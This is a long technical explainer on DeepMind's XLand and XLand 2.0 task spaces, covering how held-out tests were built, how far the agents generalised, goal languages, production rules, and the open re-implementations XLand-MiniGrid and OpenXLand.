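The final agents earned reward in almost all the generated games that Stooke and colleagues held out of training, and in 36 of 42 hand-designed tasks. The games were new, but they consisted of atoms of the goal language that the generator also used in training, and the agents had probably seen many of the goals before.

### What stayed out of training

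Stooke and colleagues first made a set of games in which no two were equivalent, even after recolouring, and split it into a test set and a validation set. They used the validation set to compare agents during training and the test set to report results. The generator rejected any training game that matched a game in either set, again allowing for recolouring, and any training world that matched a test or validation world.

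The rule on recolouring makes the test stricter, because a network that encodes colours separately would generalise fairly easily to a familiar game in new colours.

In another respect the procedure is lenient, because it excludes whole games rather than single goals. A goal can appear in both training and testing if the opponent's goal is different. For example, hide and seek was a held-out game, but the agents did train on the goal "see the other player" with co-players that had a different goal.

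An agent never receives its co-player's goal, so if its own goal is familiar, a held-out game can differ from a training game only in how the co-player behaves. Two of the seven test co-players ignore their goals, since one never moves and the other acts at random. With either of them, a held-out game with a familiar goal is new only in its map.

How many goals were familiar depends on their length. With 212 atoms, each plain or negated, these are the possible options:

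| Atoms in the option | Possible options |
|---|---|
| 1 | 424 |
| 2 | 89,464 |
| 3 | 12,524,960 |

An agent that played 700,000 games had probably met nearly every achievable one-atom option many times, but most three-atom options in the test set were probably new to it. Even if every game had given the agent three new three-atom options, it would have practised only 2.1 million, or about a sixth of the total. The real share is probably much lower because many games had fewer or shorter options, although the agents also learned by imitation from earlier generations that had practised other options.

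The paper is less clear about how similar the training games could be to the test games. According to the main text, the validation set leaves out all games and worlds "within a certain distance" of the test set. The appendix it refers to describes only the check for equivalence, and neither specifies the distance. For training games, both passages mention only rejecting matches, so a training game could differ from a test game by a single atom.

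### The two sets of tests

The generated test set contains 1,678 pairings of a world and a game. The agent plays each pairing with all seven co-players, which makes 11,746 tasks. Two of the co-players ignore their goals, and the other five are agents from earlier phases of the project, including one trained only on single-atom games. The final agents never trained with them.

Most of the test worlds came from a separate process in which an agent learned to find one object while a program repeatedly altered the maps. The program kept a new map only if the agent succeeded at least once in 100 episodes but in fewer than half of them, so the maps became harder as the agent improved. Stooke and colleagues took worlds evenly from the early and late stages of this process and added some maps with features it rarely produced, such as a central island or a narrow passage between two areas.

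It can be hard to tell which skills a generated task requires, so Stooke and colleagues also wrote 42 tasks by hand. Some are versions of known games, such as capture the flag, hide and seek, and king of the hill. Others test one ability. In Object Permanence, the agent sees a black cube on one side and a yellow cube on the other, and has to choose a path that takes both out of sight. The easiest task, Stay Where You Spawn, rewards the agent for staying at its starting position. Many of the 42 tasks would rarely or never appear in the generator's output.

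### How the agents scored

Stooke and colleagues report percentiles of the normalised score, which compares the agent with a reference group of other agents, because a simple average would hide failures and give most weight to tasks where high returns are possible. The return on each goal is an average over many worlds, measured with the co-players and opposing goals that make it lowest. With 100 goals, the 10th percentile is roughly the tenth-lowest score. The team ignores scores above the median, so an agent cannot make up for many failures by excelling at a few games.

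| Result on the generated test set | Best agent after generation 2 | Final agent, generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 91% | 95% |
| 10th percentile | 23% | 82% |
| Median | 79% | 112% |

The median can exceed 100 per cent because the reference group for the test set is fixed and excludes the final agent, which can therefore do better than every member. If the reference agents can earn 400 points on a goal and the new agent earns 448, its score is 112 per cent. A fixed group allows a fair comparison between generations. During training, Stooke and colleagues added the best agent of each generation to the reference group for the validation set, which raised the standard.

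A median of 112 per cent means that the final agent beat the reference by at least 12 per cent on half of the goals. It does not measure how close the agent came to the best possible result. A return of 448 is close to perfect if the goal takes 400 timesteps to reach, but only about half the maximum if it takes 20.

Stooke and colleagues report that the final agent's average return on the hand-written tasks was 585. No policy can earn more than 900, so this is at least 65 per cent of the best possible average.

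The normalised scores also varied with the form of the goal. They were higher when the goal had more atoms, when it had fewer options, when more atoms had to change before the agent could earn reward, and when the goal concerned two objects instead of the player. Stooke and colleagues conclude that their agents improved most on the hardest parts of the game space.

These results are relative to the reference agents, some of which had trained only on simpler games. A high score on goals with many atoms may partly reflect how badly the reference agents did on them, so it does not show that the final agent earned more points from long options than from short ones.

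### Progress on games outside training

The agents also got better at held-out games during training. Stooke and colleagues saved 13 copies of a fifth-generation agent at equal intervals and had every copy play hide and seek against every other in 1,000 worlds. Later copies were better at both hiding and seeking. They had never trained on the game or against one another, so the improvement must have come from skills they learned in other games.

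The same 13 copies played a small game about avoiding conflict. One player earns reward if either the purple or the yellow sphere is on the orange floor, and the other if the yellow sphere is on the grey floor. The first player starts equally far from both spheres. With more training, the agents more often chose the purple sphere, which the other player did not need. On average, this did not necessarily raise their return. All the episodes took place in one world, so the result may depend on its layout.

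The fifth-generation agent played some of the hand-written games better than the fourth. In capture the flag, the fourth-generation agent often reached the opponent's cube but could not find its way home, whereas the fifth usually could. As a seeker, the fourth stood still once it saw its opponent, while the fifth followed closely and rarely lost sight of it.

In one version of XRPS, the game based on rock-paper-scissors, the opponent always tries to hold the yellow sphere. The simplest response is to pick up the purple sphere, which beats yellow. The fifth-generation agent instead took the yellow sphere from its opponent and held it, which also earns reward. Neither generation deliberately went for the purple sphere, so the agents did not make full use of the three options in their goal.

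### Did they earn reward in every solvable task?

The abstract of the XLand paper contains a strong claim: the agent earns reward in every "humanly solvable" evaluation level. Participation on the generated test set was 95 per cent, so the claim depends on whether the remaining tasks were impossible. Stooke and colleagues found four reasons for the failures:

- The goal required the co-player to stand on a particular floor.
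- The goal required the co-player to hold an object.
- In one task, a rare physics error put the necessary object out of reach.
- In another, two atoms together required the co-player to be on a given floor.

A player usually can't make an uncooperative co-player do these things. But "impossible" may be too strong for some tasks about floors. Players can push each other, as the agents did in king of the hill, and the tagging gadget returns a player to its starting position. In some worlds, pushing or tagging could put a co-player on the right floor. Stooke and colleagues describe no trials with human players, so they appear to have decided themselves what a human could solve.

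The standard for success is also low, since one rewarded timestep out of 900 counts as participation. With that qualification, the claim is plausible for the generated test set. It does not hold for the hand-written tasks, six of which brought the final agent no reward:

| Task | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|
| Find Cube With Teaser | Get near a cube that it can see but cannot walk straight to |
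| Make Follow Easy | Lead a co-player that follows it onto a particular floor |
| Make Follow Hard | Do the same with a smaller, higher floor |
| Sheep Herder | Make the co-player stand near certain objects |
| Tool Use Climb 1 | Use objects to reach a higher floor |
| Tool Use Gap 2 | Reach an object on the far side of a wide gap |

Most of these goals need only a very short formula. The atom near(me, black cube) would be enough for a task like the first, and on(opponent, red floor) for a task like the second. The agents had no trouble with near(me, black cube) in ordinary worlds, but they lacked the behaviour that these worlds and co-players required, such as making a detour or building a ramp.

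The training worlds explain some of the failures. The generator never produced pits that a player could not escape, and in the gap tasks the agents walked into the chasm and stayed there. It also made every important area accessible, so agents seldom had a reason to build anything. A slightly wider range of training worlds could plausibly have taught them the missing skills for pits and ramps, although Stooke and colleagues did not test this.

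It is less convincing for Make Follow and Sheep Herder. The generator could propose goals about a co-player's position, but most were impossible with ordinary co-players, so the filter on training tasks removed them as too hard. To practise steering a co-player, the agents would have needed co-players that responded to them. They would also have had to experiment to discover that a co-player wants to follow, since their input doesn't show this.

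In one episode, an agent's goal was to be near a purple pyramid on a higher floor, but there was no ramp. The agent circled the platform and began to throw objects. After about five seconds, a slab landed with one end on the upper floor. The agent froze the slab in place with its gadget, walked up it and reached the pyramid. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent was either searching for a hidden ramp or had a general habit of disturbing things when it did not know what to do. If it was a habit, the solution began with luck, though the agent still had to recognise and use the result. The failure in Tool Use Climb 1, whose description is very similar, suggests that such successes were not dependable.

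### Changing the goal in mid-episode

During training, an agent's goal never changed within an episode. To see what would happen if it did, Stooke and colleagues took 500 test tasks with single-atom goals and a co-player that never moved. They lengthened each episode by half, to 1,350 timesteps, changed the agent's goal after the first 450, and counted only the reward from the remaining 900.

DeepMind ran tasks in which the goal changed mid-episode, both with the agent's memory intact and with it erased at the change, as if a new episode had begun. The agent scored almost exactly the same either way, so the old goal did not seem to mislead it. This fits the design of the network, whose memory does not receive the goal.

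Agents that kept their memory when the goal changed gained no clear advantage over agents that started afresh, though having had a minute to look around might have helped them find things faster. Either they made little use of what they had seen, or some confusion about the change of goal cancelled the benefit.

The agents had also practised single-atom goals the most. The experiment shows that an agent can switch from one familiar goal to another at an unfamiliar time, but not how it would handle a change from one long formula to another, or a change that removed the option it was pursuing.

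### Learning a held-out task with extra practice

Stooke and colleagues also tested whether broad training makes it easier to learn a particular task later. They fine-tuned the final agent on some of the hand-written tasks, training it further on each for 100 million timesteps, which took about 30 minutes. They compared the result with the same agent before fine-tuning and with a new agent trained on the task from scratch for the same time.

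| Agent | Average return as a share of 900 |
|---|---|
| New agent, 100 million timesteps | 9% |
| Final agent, no extra training | 39% |
| Final agent, fine-tuned | 77% |

The new agent earned no reward on most of the tasks. The fine-tuned agent improved on all of them and learned to lead its co-player to the target floor in Make Follow Easy, so that task was solvable. The agent's earlier failure on it contradicts the abstract's claim if "evaluation levels" includes the hand-written tasks.

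The final agent began at 39 per cent on the tasks chosen for fine-tuning, compared with 65 per cent across all 42 tasks, so the chosen tasks were harder for it than average. Its average return roughly doubled during fine-tuning. Stooke and colleagues also report an average improvement of 340 per cent. This is presumably the mean of each task's percentage gain, which gives a lot of weight to tasks with very low starting scores.

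The thirty minutes of training covered 100 million timesteps, which is about 111,000 episodes, or five months of play at normal speed, on a single task. The comparison with a new agent leaves out the 200 billion timesteps that the final agent had already completed. It shows that earlier training can greatly reduce the training needed for later tasks. Whether the total amount of training is worthwhile depends on how many new tasks the agent will have to learn.

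### Which kind of generalisation was it?

An agent can meet something new in a goal in several ways, and the XLand tests cover them very unevenly:

| What is new | Example | Tested in XLand? |
|---|---|---|
| A combination of known atoms | Training on "A and B" and on C, testing on "A and C" | Yes, throughout the generated test set |
| The length of an option | Training on up to three atoms, testing on four | Perhaps, in one hand-written task |
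| An atom made of known parts | Holding other objects and seeing yellow pyramids in training, holding a yellow pyramid in the test | No |
| A word | Testing on near(me, purple slab), when no training goal mentions slabs | No |

The strongest evidence of generalisation is for new combinations of atoms. The agents did well on test games whose goals had several atoms, though they could have practised only a small fraction of the possible three-atom options. But the scores do not separate options that were new to the agent from those it had seen in training. A clearer test would withhold certain pairs of atoms from every training goal and compare the agent's returns on goals with and without those pairs.

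Evidence about longer options comes from Catch Em All, the cooperative task with five objects, which needs at least four "near" atoms in one option. The network's input has room for six. The agent earned reward here, which suggests it could act on a longer option than any in its training. However, Stooke and colleagues do not give the formula, and the agent had a partner with the same goal, which could have brought an object that the agent overlooked.

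No experiment withheld particular atoms from training. The printed list of atoms omits the red floor, but the list is probably incomplete, since an agent could hardly have understood a colour code it had never met in training. Withholding a few atoms would have shown whether splitting atoms into parts, as the goal encoder does, helps an agent interpret new ones.

### Held-out combinations in a smaller world

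An earlier experiment did withhold such combinations. In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to follow short written instructions in a simulated 3D room. The agent learned to find every object in a set but to lift only some of them, and was then tested on lifting the others. For instance, it could have encountered "lift" and "pencil" in separate training instructions, but never in the same one.

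The agent lifted the held-out objects with near-perfect accuracy. In a harder version, it learned to lift every object but to put only some of them on a bed or a tray, and it then placed the remaining objects correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. The network had no special module for combining words, so an XLand agent might also handle a new atom such as hold(me, yellow pyramid), although lifting in this room hardly depended on an object's shape.

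Hill and colleagues repeated the "put" test in different environments with only ten objects, three of which the agent had practised putting on the bed. It placed the other seven correctly 63 per cent of the time in the 3D room, but only 40 per cent of the time in a flat grid seen from above. Centring the grid view on the agent raised accuracy to 60 per cent. A view that moves with the agent shows the same object in many positions, which seems to help the agent separate the object from its location. XLand agents have such a view, so their results may be partly due to it as well as to the variety of goals.

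### The problem of "not"

Negation was much harder. Hill and colleagues placed two objects in the room and gave instructions such as "find a box" and "find something that is not a box". The agent learned plain instructions for every object, but negated instructions for only some. The test used negated instructions for the rest. With two objects to choose from, guessing would be right half the time.

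| Objects negated in training | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on held-out objects |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 40 | 97% | 60% |
| 100 | 91% | 78% |

After training with six objects, the agent did worse than guessing on held-out ones. When told to find something that was not a particular held-out object, it went to that object more than half the time. Hill and colleagues suspect it had learned "not a box" as a list of the other training objects instead of a rule that applies to any noun. Training with more objects made such lists less useful, and accuracy on new objects rose even as training accuracy fell.

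XLand offers no comparable test. Its generator can use any atom in plain or negated form, so no negated atom was excluded from training. Good scores on goals with "not" do not show that the agents understood negation as a general operation, because they could have learned each negated atom separately.

Negation also requires different behaviour in XLand. "Find something that is not a box" requires the agent to find another object, whereas not(hold(me, black cube)) is already true for a player who does nothing. Many negated atoms only require the agent to leave things as they are, but others, such as keeping out of an opponent's sight, take effort. An average over all goals with negated atoms would combine both kinds.

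*Systematic Generalisation of Temporal Tasks through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (León, Shanahan and Belardinelli, 2020) found that generalisation depends on the network's design as well as the number of examples. The researchers trained agents in grid worlds modelled on the game Minecraft, with instructions such as "get gold" and "get something different from mud". They report that agents could apply negation to new objects after only about six training instructions, provided that the part of the network that processes images suited the grid.

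That part uses small filters that move across the image in steps. If the filter size and the step divide evenly into the size of a grid tile, each output describes whole tiles instead of parts of several. The strictest version also has exactly one output position per tile. All the designs did about equally well on the training instructions, but only those that fitted the grid followed new ones correctly, so high training scores did not predict which agents would generalise. Fitting the filters to a grid does not carry over directly to XLand, where the camera image has no fixed tiles.

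León and colleagues also used a check that would be useful in XLand. An agent that moves around well can outscore random play even if it misreads its instructions, so they gave each agent two kinds of new instructions. Reliable instructions pointed to an object with a reward, and deceptive ones to an object with a penalty. An agent should do much better with reliable instructions if it follows them, and equally well with both kinds if it ignores them.

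The XLand experiment with a changing goal does not show whether the agent uses its goal, because an agent that ignored its goal would also perform the same before and after the change. The two Object Permanence tasks are more informative because they use the same arrangement with different target cubes, and the agent earned reward in both. But the agent needed only one rewarded timestep in each task, so it could have gone the wrong way first. A test equivalent to a deceptive instruction would give the agent one goal, compute its reward from another, and check whether its return falls.

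A follow-up, *In a Nutshell, the Human Asked for This* (León, Shanahan and Belardinelli, 2021), shows why the check is worthwhile. It trained agents on at least 200,000 instructions, such as "avoid grass until you reach an axe or a sword", and tested them on more than 65,000 others. In one environment, the test instructions named objects the agents had never seen. In the other, they used combinations withheld from training. For example, an agent whose training instructions mentioned orange lava only as something to reach might then have to avoid it.

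León and colleagues compared four standard network designs in the Minecraft-like world. Only two followed the new instructions correctly, and negation was particularly difficult. After they reorganised the networks, three of the four followed the instructions correctly. The reorganised networks have two streams of information. One describes the surroundings without access to the instruction, and the other combines the surroundings and the instruction into a short summary of the current goal. On the largest maps, the best reorganised network scored 33 per cent higher than the best standard one in the Minecraft-like world and 22 per cent higher in the other world.

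Performance on new instructions dropped when the first stream could see the instruction or when the summary was larger. In both cases the network could tie its representation of the world to the objects that had mattered in training. XLand's agents have a similar separation between memory and goal. The grid-world results support the idea that this separation helped XLand's agents with unfamiliar goals, but Stooke and colleagues did not test it on its own.

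## Why did XLand's successor drop the ands and ors?

In XLand 2.0, the environment DeepMind built for its 2023 agent AdA, every goal contains a single relation, such as hold(me, black cube). Production rules, which remove objects and create others, provide the rest of a task's structure. For example, there may be no black cube at the start, so the player has to make one by bringing two other objects together. If the rule is hidden, the player also has to find out which two objects to use by experimenting.

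### What changed in the goals

An appendix to *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* lists the differences from the 2021 language:

- A goal is one relation or its negation, with no "and" or "or".
- The relations that referred to floors are gone. A task can instead include frozen objects, which players cannot move. A goal that names a frozen object sends the player to a fixed place, much as a floor colour did.
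- A new relation, touching(a, b), is true when a and b are in contact, to within a millimetre.

XLand 2.0 keeps the relations near, see and hold. The single-player experiments used an earlier version of XLand 2.0 without frozen objects, so their goals could not use a floor or a frozen object to mark a place.

XLand's successor has far fewer possible goals than the 2021 version, which had more than 10¹⁸. There are 12 kinds of object (cubes, spheres, pyramids and walls, each in three colours), and the paper counts seven predicates. Filling both places of each predicate with objects gives 7 × 12 × 12 = 1,008 goals, plus some that mention players.

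AdA's single-player training drew on a pool of 25 billion tasks, so an average goal occurs in roughly 25 million of them. The test set excludes any game whose combination of goal and rules is in the training set. Nearly all of the test goals must still appear in the training set, so a held-out game in XLand 2.0 is new mainly because of its rules.

### How production rules work

A production rule has a condition, written in the same way as a goal, and a list of objects to create. Suppose the condition is near(yellow sphere, black cube) and the list contains a purple cube:

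1. The simulator checks the condition while the player acts.
2. When the sphere comes within a metre of the cube, the simulator removes both.
3. A purple cube appears.

The list can contain several objects or none. If it is empty, the sphere and the cube vanish. A new object can meet the condition of another rule, so rules can form chains.

AdA always receives its goal, as the 2021 agent did, but a task can hide information about its rules in three ways:

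| What the task hides | What the player knows about the rule |
|---|---|
| Nothing | near(yellow sphere, black cube) creates a purple cube |
| The whole rule | There is a rule |
| An object, here the black cube | near(yellow sphere, hidden object 1) creates a purple cube |
| The relation | Hidden relation 1 between the yellow sphere and the black cube creates a purple cube |

A hidden object has the same number in every rule. If "hidden object 1" occurs in two rules, the player knows that both involve the same kind of object and needs to identify it only once.

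Players can rarely work out hidden rules in a single attempt, so AdA plays each task several times in a row. In training, each task had one to six of these trials, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. AdA keeps its memory between trials. The world returns to its starting state, except that the player may face a different way.

In a hand-written test task called Wrong Pair Disappears, the goal is to hold a black cube, but there is none at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube and another destroys the objects needed to make it. A player that triggers the wrong rule loses that trial but learns what to avoid in the next one.

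### The stated reason and two likely ones

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* justifies the simpler goals in one sentence, on the grounds that production rules can already require a player to satisfy several predicates in sequence, or give it several ways to reach a desired state. This explains why the team thought it could do without "and" and "or", but not why it preferred to. Two other reasons seem likely, though both are inferences.

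The first reason is that the team wanted an agent that improves over repeated attempts. A 2021 goal, however long, specifies for the agent exactly which states earn reward. The agent may have to explore the map, but it has nothing to discover about the task's logic. The agent can learn a hidden rule only by acting, and it can then use the rule in the next trial.

The second is that simple goals make solvable tasks easier to generate. The generator for XLand 2.0 starts with the objects in the goal and adds rules that lead to them. A goal with one relation involves at most two objects, but an option with three could involve six. The generator would then have to make sure that creating one object did not use up another.

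The agent's input format did not rule out ands and ors. AdA still receives the two six-by-six grids that encoded options in 2021, but one has content only in its first row and the other never changes. Both are leftovers from the earlier system, according to the paper. The input for each production rule also has room for three relations in the condition, although every task in the experiments used only one.

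### Translating goals into rules

Take the 2021 goal "hold the purple sphere, or have the black cube near the yellow cube". In XLand 2.0, a designer can write two rules that create the same object:

- hold(me, purple sphere) creates a black pyramid
- near(black cube, yellow cube) creates a black pyramid

The goal is near(me, black pyramid), but the world starts without a black pyramid. Either rule makes the goal achievable, so together they work as an "or".

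The translation is not exact, because the two versions give reward at different times. Under the 2021 formula, the player earns reward for as long as it holds the sphere. In the new version, holding the sphere only creates the pyramid, and the player earns reward for staying near the pyramid, whichever rule produced it.

A chain of rules expresses order, which the 2021 language could not do at all. "Go to the purple cube, then to the yellow sphere" becomes:

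- near(me, purple cube) creates a black cube
- near(black cube, yellow sphere) creates a black pyramid

The goal is hold(me, black pyramid). The player cannot start with the sphere, because the second rule needs a black cube, which doesn't exist until the player has visited the purple one. The black cube is also a visible record of that visit.

Rules can branch as well. If a rule needs two objects and each comes from a rule of its own, the player has to trigger both earlier rules but can choose the order. For example, in a test task called Crafting Pyramid, the player uses seven rules to combine eight objects into four, then two, then one. Requiring both earlier rules is a kind of "and", but it applies to things that have happened rather than to things that are true now.

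### What the translation loses

The 2021 puzzle with three cubes in a line cannot be translated exactly into XLand 2.0, because a goal there can include only one of the puzzle's three conditions.

Moving another condition into a rule does not help. If near(black cube, purple cube) triggers a rule, the simulator removes both cubes as soon as they come close, and the player can never finish the line. A rule can recreate the cubes if its list of objects to create includes them. Even then, it responds only at the moment its condition becomes true, and nothing requires the cubes to stay where they are.

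The report's first example, "hold the purple sphere while near the yellow cube", fails for the same reason. A rule with the condition hold(me, purple sphere) takes the sphere out of the player's grip. The closest single relation is near(purple sphere, yellow cube), which can also be true when the player is somewhere else.

AdA earns reward on every frame in which its goal holds, so a designer can still give it the goal of keeping one condition true, but can no longer require two conditions to stay true together.

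### Rules as prohibitions

Production rules can also express the condition that something must never happen, which the 2021 goals could not. In Push, Don't Lift, two hidden rules destroy any object the player lifts, so the player has to push the cubes into place with its body. A lifted cube is gone for the rest of the trial, whereas a 2021 goal could only withhold reward during the lift.

This works only if the goal needs the object. When a goal is negated, destroying an object may be the easiest way to achieve it. In the test task Antimatter, the goal is that no black sphere and yellow sphere "see" each other. A rule destroys any such pair that touches, so part of the solution is to make the spheres disappear.

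Stop Rolling, the 2021 task of keeping a sphere off the red floor without holding it, would therefore go wrong if translated carelessly. Suppose a frozen yellow wall at the foot of the slope replaces the red floor. The goal is not(near(purple sphere, yellow wall)), and a rule meant to forbid holding destroys the sphere if the player holds it. If a missing sphere satisfies the goal, as Antimatter suggests, the player can pick the sphere up once and collect reward until the trial ends.

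### How the generator builds a task

The AdA team generated its tasks in advance and stored them in a pool. To make a single-player task, the generator takes a world produced by the 2021 method and adds a game:

1. Draw a goal at random, made of a relation, two objects and possibly a "not".
2. Choose a chain length from one to four, and add that many rules, which the player must trigger in sequence to obtain the objects in the goal.
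3. Place the objects that the first rule needs, with up to ten distractors, which play no part in the chain or the goal.
4. Add dead-end rules. These use up distractors or objects from the chain, and create only distractors.
5. Choose at random which parts of the rules to hide, and in which of the three ways.

A task with a chain of two might look like this:

| Part of the task | Content |
|---|---|
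| Goal | hold(me, black cube) |
| First rule | near(black sphere, yellow cube) creates a purple sphere and a yellow pyramid |
| Second rule | touching(purple sphere, yellow pyramid) creates a black cube |
| Dead end | near(purple sphere, black pyramid) creates a purple pyramid |
| Starting objects | Black sphere, yellow cube and, as a distractor, black pyramid |

If the player carries the purple sphere too close to the black pyramid, it loses the sphere and can no longer make the black cube in that trial. According to the AdA team, dead ends like this discourage an agent from triggering every rule it can find.

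This procedure produces many sequences of steps but apparently no choices of the kind "or" expresses. Each task has one chain of rules, and a dead end never creates a useful object, so no two rules offer different ways to the same result. Some hand-written test tasks do include alternatives, such as one where a hidden rule provides a shortcut past a longer chain of visible rules. The paper presents production rules as a substitute for both sequence and choice, but its training tasks seem to use only sequence systematically.

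The generator makes a two-player task from a single-player one by replacing some references to the first player with references to the second and giving both players the same goal. It also chooses separately what to hide from each player, so one may know a rule that the other has to discover or learn by watching. All these games are fully cooperative. AdA's training has neither the competitive games of 2021, such as hide and seek, nor the search for games with a chosen competitiveness and balance.

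Frozen objects appear only in the version used for the two-player experiments, which mixed single-player and two-player tasks equally. Half of the tasks could contain them. In those tasks, the generator froze each kind of starting object with 20 per cent probability, as long as the task remained solvable.

### What the 10⁴⁰ tasks are

The paper reports that goals and production rules can generate at least 10⁴⁰ distinct tasks. A footnote gives the assumptions: four shapes, three colours, seven predicates, at most five rules that each create at most three objects, seven options for hiding, and at most 20 objects in the scene. It does not show the calculation, but one way of combining these numbers gives a similar result:

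| Part of the task | Possibilities |
|---|---|
| Goal | 1,008 |
| Five production rules | 1.7 × 10²⁶ |
| Up to 20 starting objects of 12 kinds | 2.3 × 10⁸ |
| Seven hiding options for each rule | 16,807 |
| All combinations | 6 × 10⁴¹ |

The second row comes from 1,008 possible conditions and 455 possible sets of up to three new objects, which give 458,640 rules. The order of the five rules does not matter. If the seven hiding options apply to the task as a whole rather than to each rule, the total falls to about 3 × 10³⁸, slightly below the published figure.

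In either case, the rules account for most of the total, and the goal contributes only a factor of about a thousand. The count leaves out the terrain, the positions of the objects and the co-players. The 2021 estimate of more than 10³⁷ games counted only pairs of goals, so the two figures are not evidence that one task space is a thousand times larger than the other.

Many of the 10⁴⁰ combinations would also make poor tasks. If the rules were drawn at random, the player would often have no way to obtain the objects in its goal, and many rules would never apply. The generator avoids this by building a chain of rules that leads to the goal, so it samples from a much more orderly subset of the combinations.

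### Two open versions

Besides XLand-MiniGrid, the grid version by Nikulin and colleagues, there is OpenXLand, a 3D version in the United Unity Universe, a free toolkit based on the Unity game engine, which Brennan, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Using Unity to Help Solve Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. Both follow XLand 2.0 more closely than the 2021 original, but they keep different parts of the old goal language:

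| Feature | XLand (2021) | XLand 2.0 | XLand-MiniGrid | OpenXLand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "And" at one moment | In goals | No | No | In rule conditions |
| "Or" | In goals | Through rules | Through rules | Through rules |
| "Not" | Yes | Yes | No | Not listed |
| "See" | Yes | Yes | No | Not yet |
| Places | Floor colours | Frozen objects | Tiles and coordinates | Not listed |
| Order of events | No | Through rules | Through rules | Through rules |
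| Reward | Every timestep the goal holds | Every timestep the goal holds | Once, on success | Every timestep the goal holds |
| Does the agent receive its goal? | Yes | Yes | Usually not | Not yet |

### XLand-MiniGrid

XLand-MiniGrid has a fixed list of 14 kinds of goal. Some resemble XLand's, such as the agent holding an object or two objects being on neighbouring tiles. Others are more specific, such as one object being directly above another or the agent standing at given coordinates. These goals cannot be combined or negated, and Nikulin and colleagues list the lack of goal composition among the library's limitations.

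There are 11 kinds of rule, each with a single output. For example, if a rule turns a blue pyramid and a purple square on neighbouring tiles into a red circle, the program replaces one of them with the circle and removes the other. To save computation, it checks this kind of rule only after the agent puts something down, so carrying the pyramid past the square has no effect.

The generator builds a tree instead of a single chain. The goal is at the root, and each rule produces an object that the level above needs. Only the objects for the outermost rules are on the grid at the start. A rule can have two inputs, each with its own branch, so the agent must often produce both inputs first, in either order. The tasks contain no deliberate "or", because no two rules in the main tree produce the same object and distractor rules never produce anything useful.

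In the main experiments, the agent receives neither the goal nor the rules, so the goal defines the reward but is no longer an instruction to the agent. Researchers can also use the library to give the agent the goal and rules, as Nikulin and colleagues did in a smaller experiment.

*State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* uses the hidden goals in a third way. During training, the agent has to predict a short description of its situation, which includes the goal and the current subgoal. The simulator finds the subgoals by working backwards from the goal through the rules. The policy never receives this description as input, so the description has a similar role to the true atom values that the 2021 agent learned to predict.

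In that study, the agent is rewarded once, when it succeeds. An episode lasts at most 243 steps, and success at step t gives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × t/243, so success at step 81 gives 0.7. The agent gets more reward for succeeding sooner, but it does not have to keep the goal true afterwards. In this respect the goals are closer to those of classical planning than to XLand's.

### OpenXLand

OpenXLand restores "and" through its rules. Brennan and colleagues allow a rule's condition to combine several predicates, which must all hold for the rule to apply. They also treat the goal as a rule that gives reward instead of creating an object. Together, these changes let designers join relations with "and" in a goal, as they could in 2021. For example, a designer could write "hold the purple sphere while near the yellow cube" as the condition of a reward rule, and the player would earn 1 point for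 each timestep in which both parts were true.

Rules in OpenXLand can also leave their objects in the world, which removes the other obstacle to keeping conditions true. A second reward rule could then, in principle, serve as a second option, though Brennan and colleagues do not describe such tasks. These tasks would also need to cap the total reward at 1, as the 2021 formula did.

The released tasks use less of this freedom than they could. They consist of six million sets of rules and six million worlds, which allow 36 trillion pairings. In each set, a chain of rules leads to a reward, and distractor rules branch off that chain. Whether a distractor is harmful depends on timing. For example, a rule that destroys a yellow cube ruins the task only if the player still needs the cube.

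OpenXLand still lacks some of the 2021 language. It has no "see" condition yet, and it cannot show the agent which rules are active. The goal is one of those rules, so the agent has to infer it from reward.

For the toolkit, Brennan and colleagues propose a test that the original XLand lacked. They suggest removing from training every task that involves certain objects, then testing agents only on those tasks. The agents would then face objects they had never met in any rule, rather than new combinations of familiar ones.

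## Did a larger and more complex task space make better agents?

AdA, DeepMind's 2023 agent, scored higher on held-out tasks when it trained on a larger pool of tasks, and a large network gained more from this than a small one. The larger pool had more maps and sets of production rules, but its goals were no richer, so the results are only indirect evidence about goal languages.

### Learning without changing the network

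AdA's weights, the numbers that determine how its network responds to inputs, stay fixed during a test, so any improvement from one trial to the next has to come from its memory. Improving this way is called in-context learning, and training an agent to do it is called meta-reinforcement learning.

AdA acquired this ability because a training episode could contain several trials of the same task. An agent that remembers which pair of objects produces a black cube gets more reward in the later trials, so training favours agents that remember and use such facts.

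*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* attributes the results to three parts of the method. The first is a memory based on a Transformer, a network that uses attention to retrieve information from its stored activity. In most experiments, the memory covered the previous 1,800 timesteps, or four minutes. A recurrent network without attention did not learn to adapt in these tasks.

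The second is a curriculum. One version filters tasks much as the 2021 system did, but compares the agent with a policy that does nothing rather than one that acts at random. The version used for the main agents keeps an archive of 1,000 tasks on which the agent's estimates of future reward were least accurate in the last trial. Both versions did far better than drawing tasks at random.

The third is distillation. For its first 4 billion timesteps, AdA also learned to imitate a smaller agent that had already been trained.

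### How well AdA adapted

The main single-player agent had 353 million parameters and trained for 100 billion timesteps, or about 420 years of play. The AdA team tested it on 1,000 held-out generated tasks with new terrain. An agent's score is its reward in the last trial divided by the best reward that a copy of AdA achieved in one trial after extra training on the test tasks.

With a single trial, AdA did as well as an agent trained only on single-trial episodes. With more trials, its score rose on over 80 per cent of the tasks. Scores rose especially sharply from one trial to two and kept rising up to 13 trials, more than twice the number in any training episode. A separate agent trained partly on two-player tasks adapted on almost 90 per cent of its held-out tasks.

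AdA received the number of remaining trials as an input but apparently didn't use it. Its first-trial scores were almost identical whether it had one trial or eight, whereas an agent that planned ahead might give up some early reward to explore when it had more trials left. The AdA team suggests that such exploration may not be worthwhile in XLand 2.0, or that training discouraged it by counting the reward from every trial.

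The team also wrote 30 single-player tasks by hand and gave them to 100 people, who first practised on 23 other tasks. People would remember a task if they played it again, so each person played each task only once, with one, two, three, five or eight trials. This gave about 19 results for each combination of task and number of trials.

Both AdA and the human players improved with more trials, and AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as the players' on most tasks. The players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the paper also plots each group's results relative to its own best. The comparison supports the claim that AdA adapts in about as many attempts as people need, but it doesn't show that AdA learns as efficiently overall, since the players had practised only briefly in XLand.

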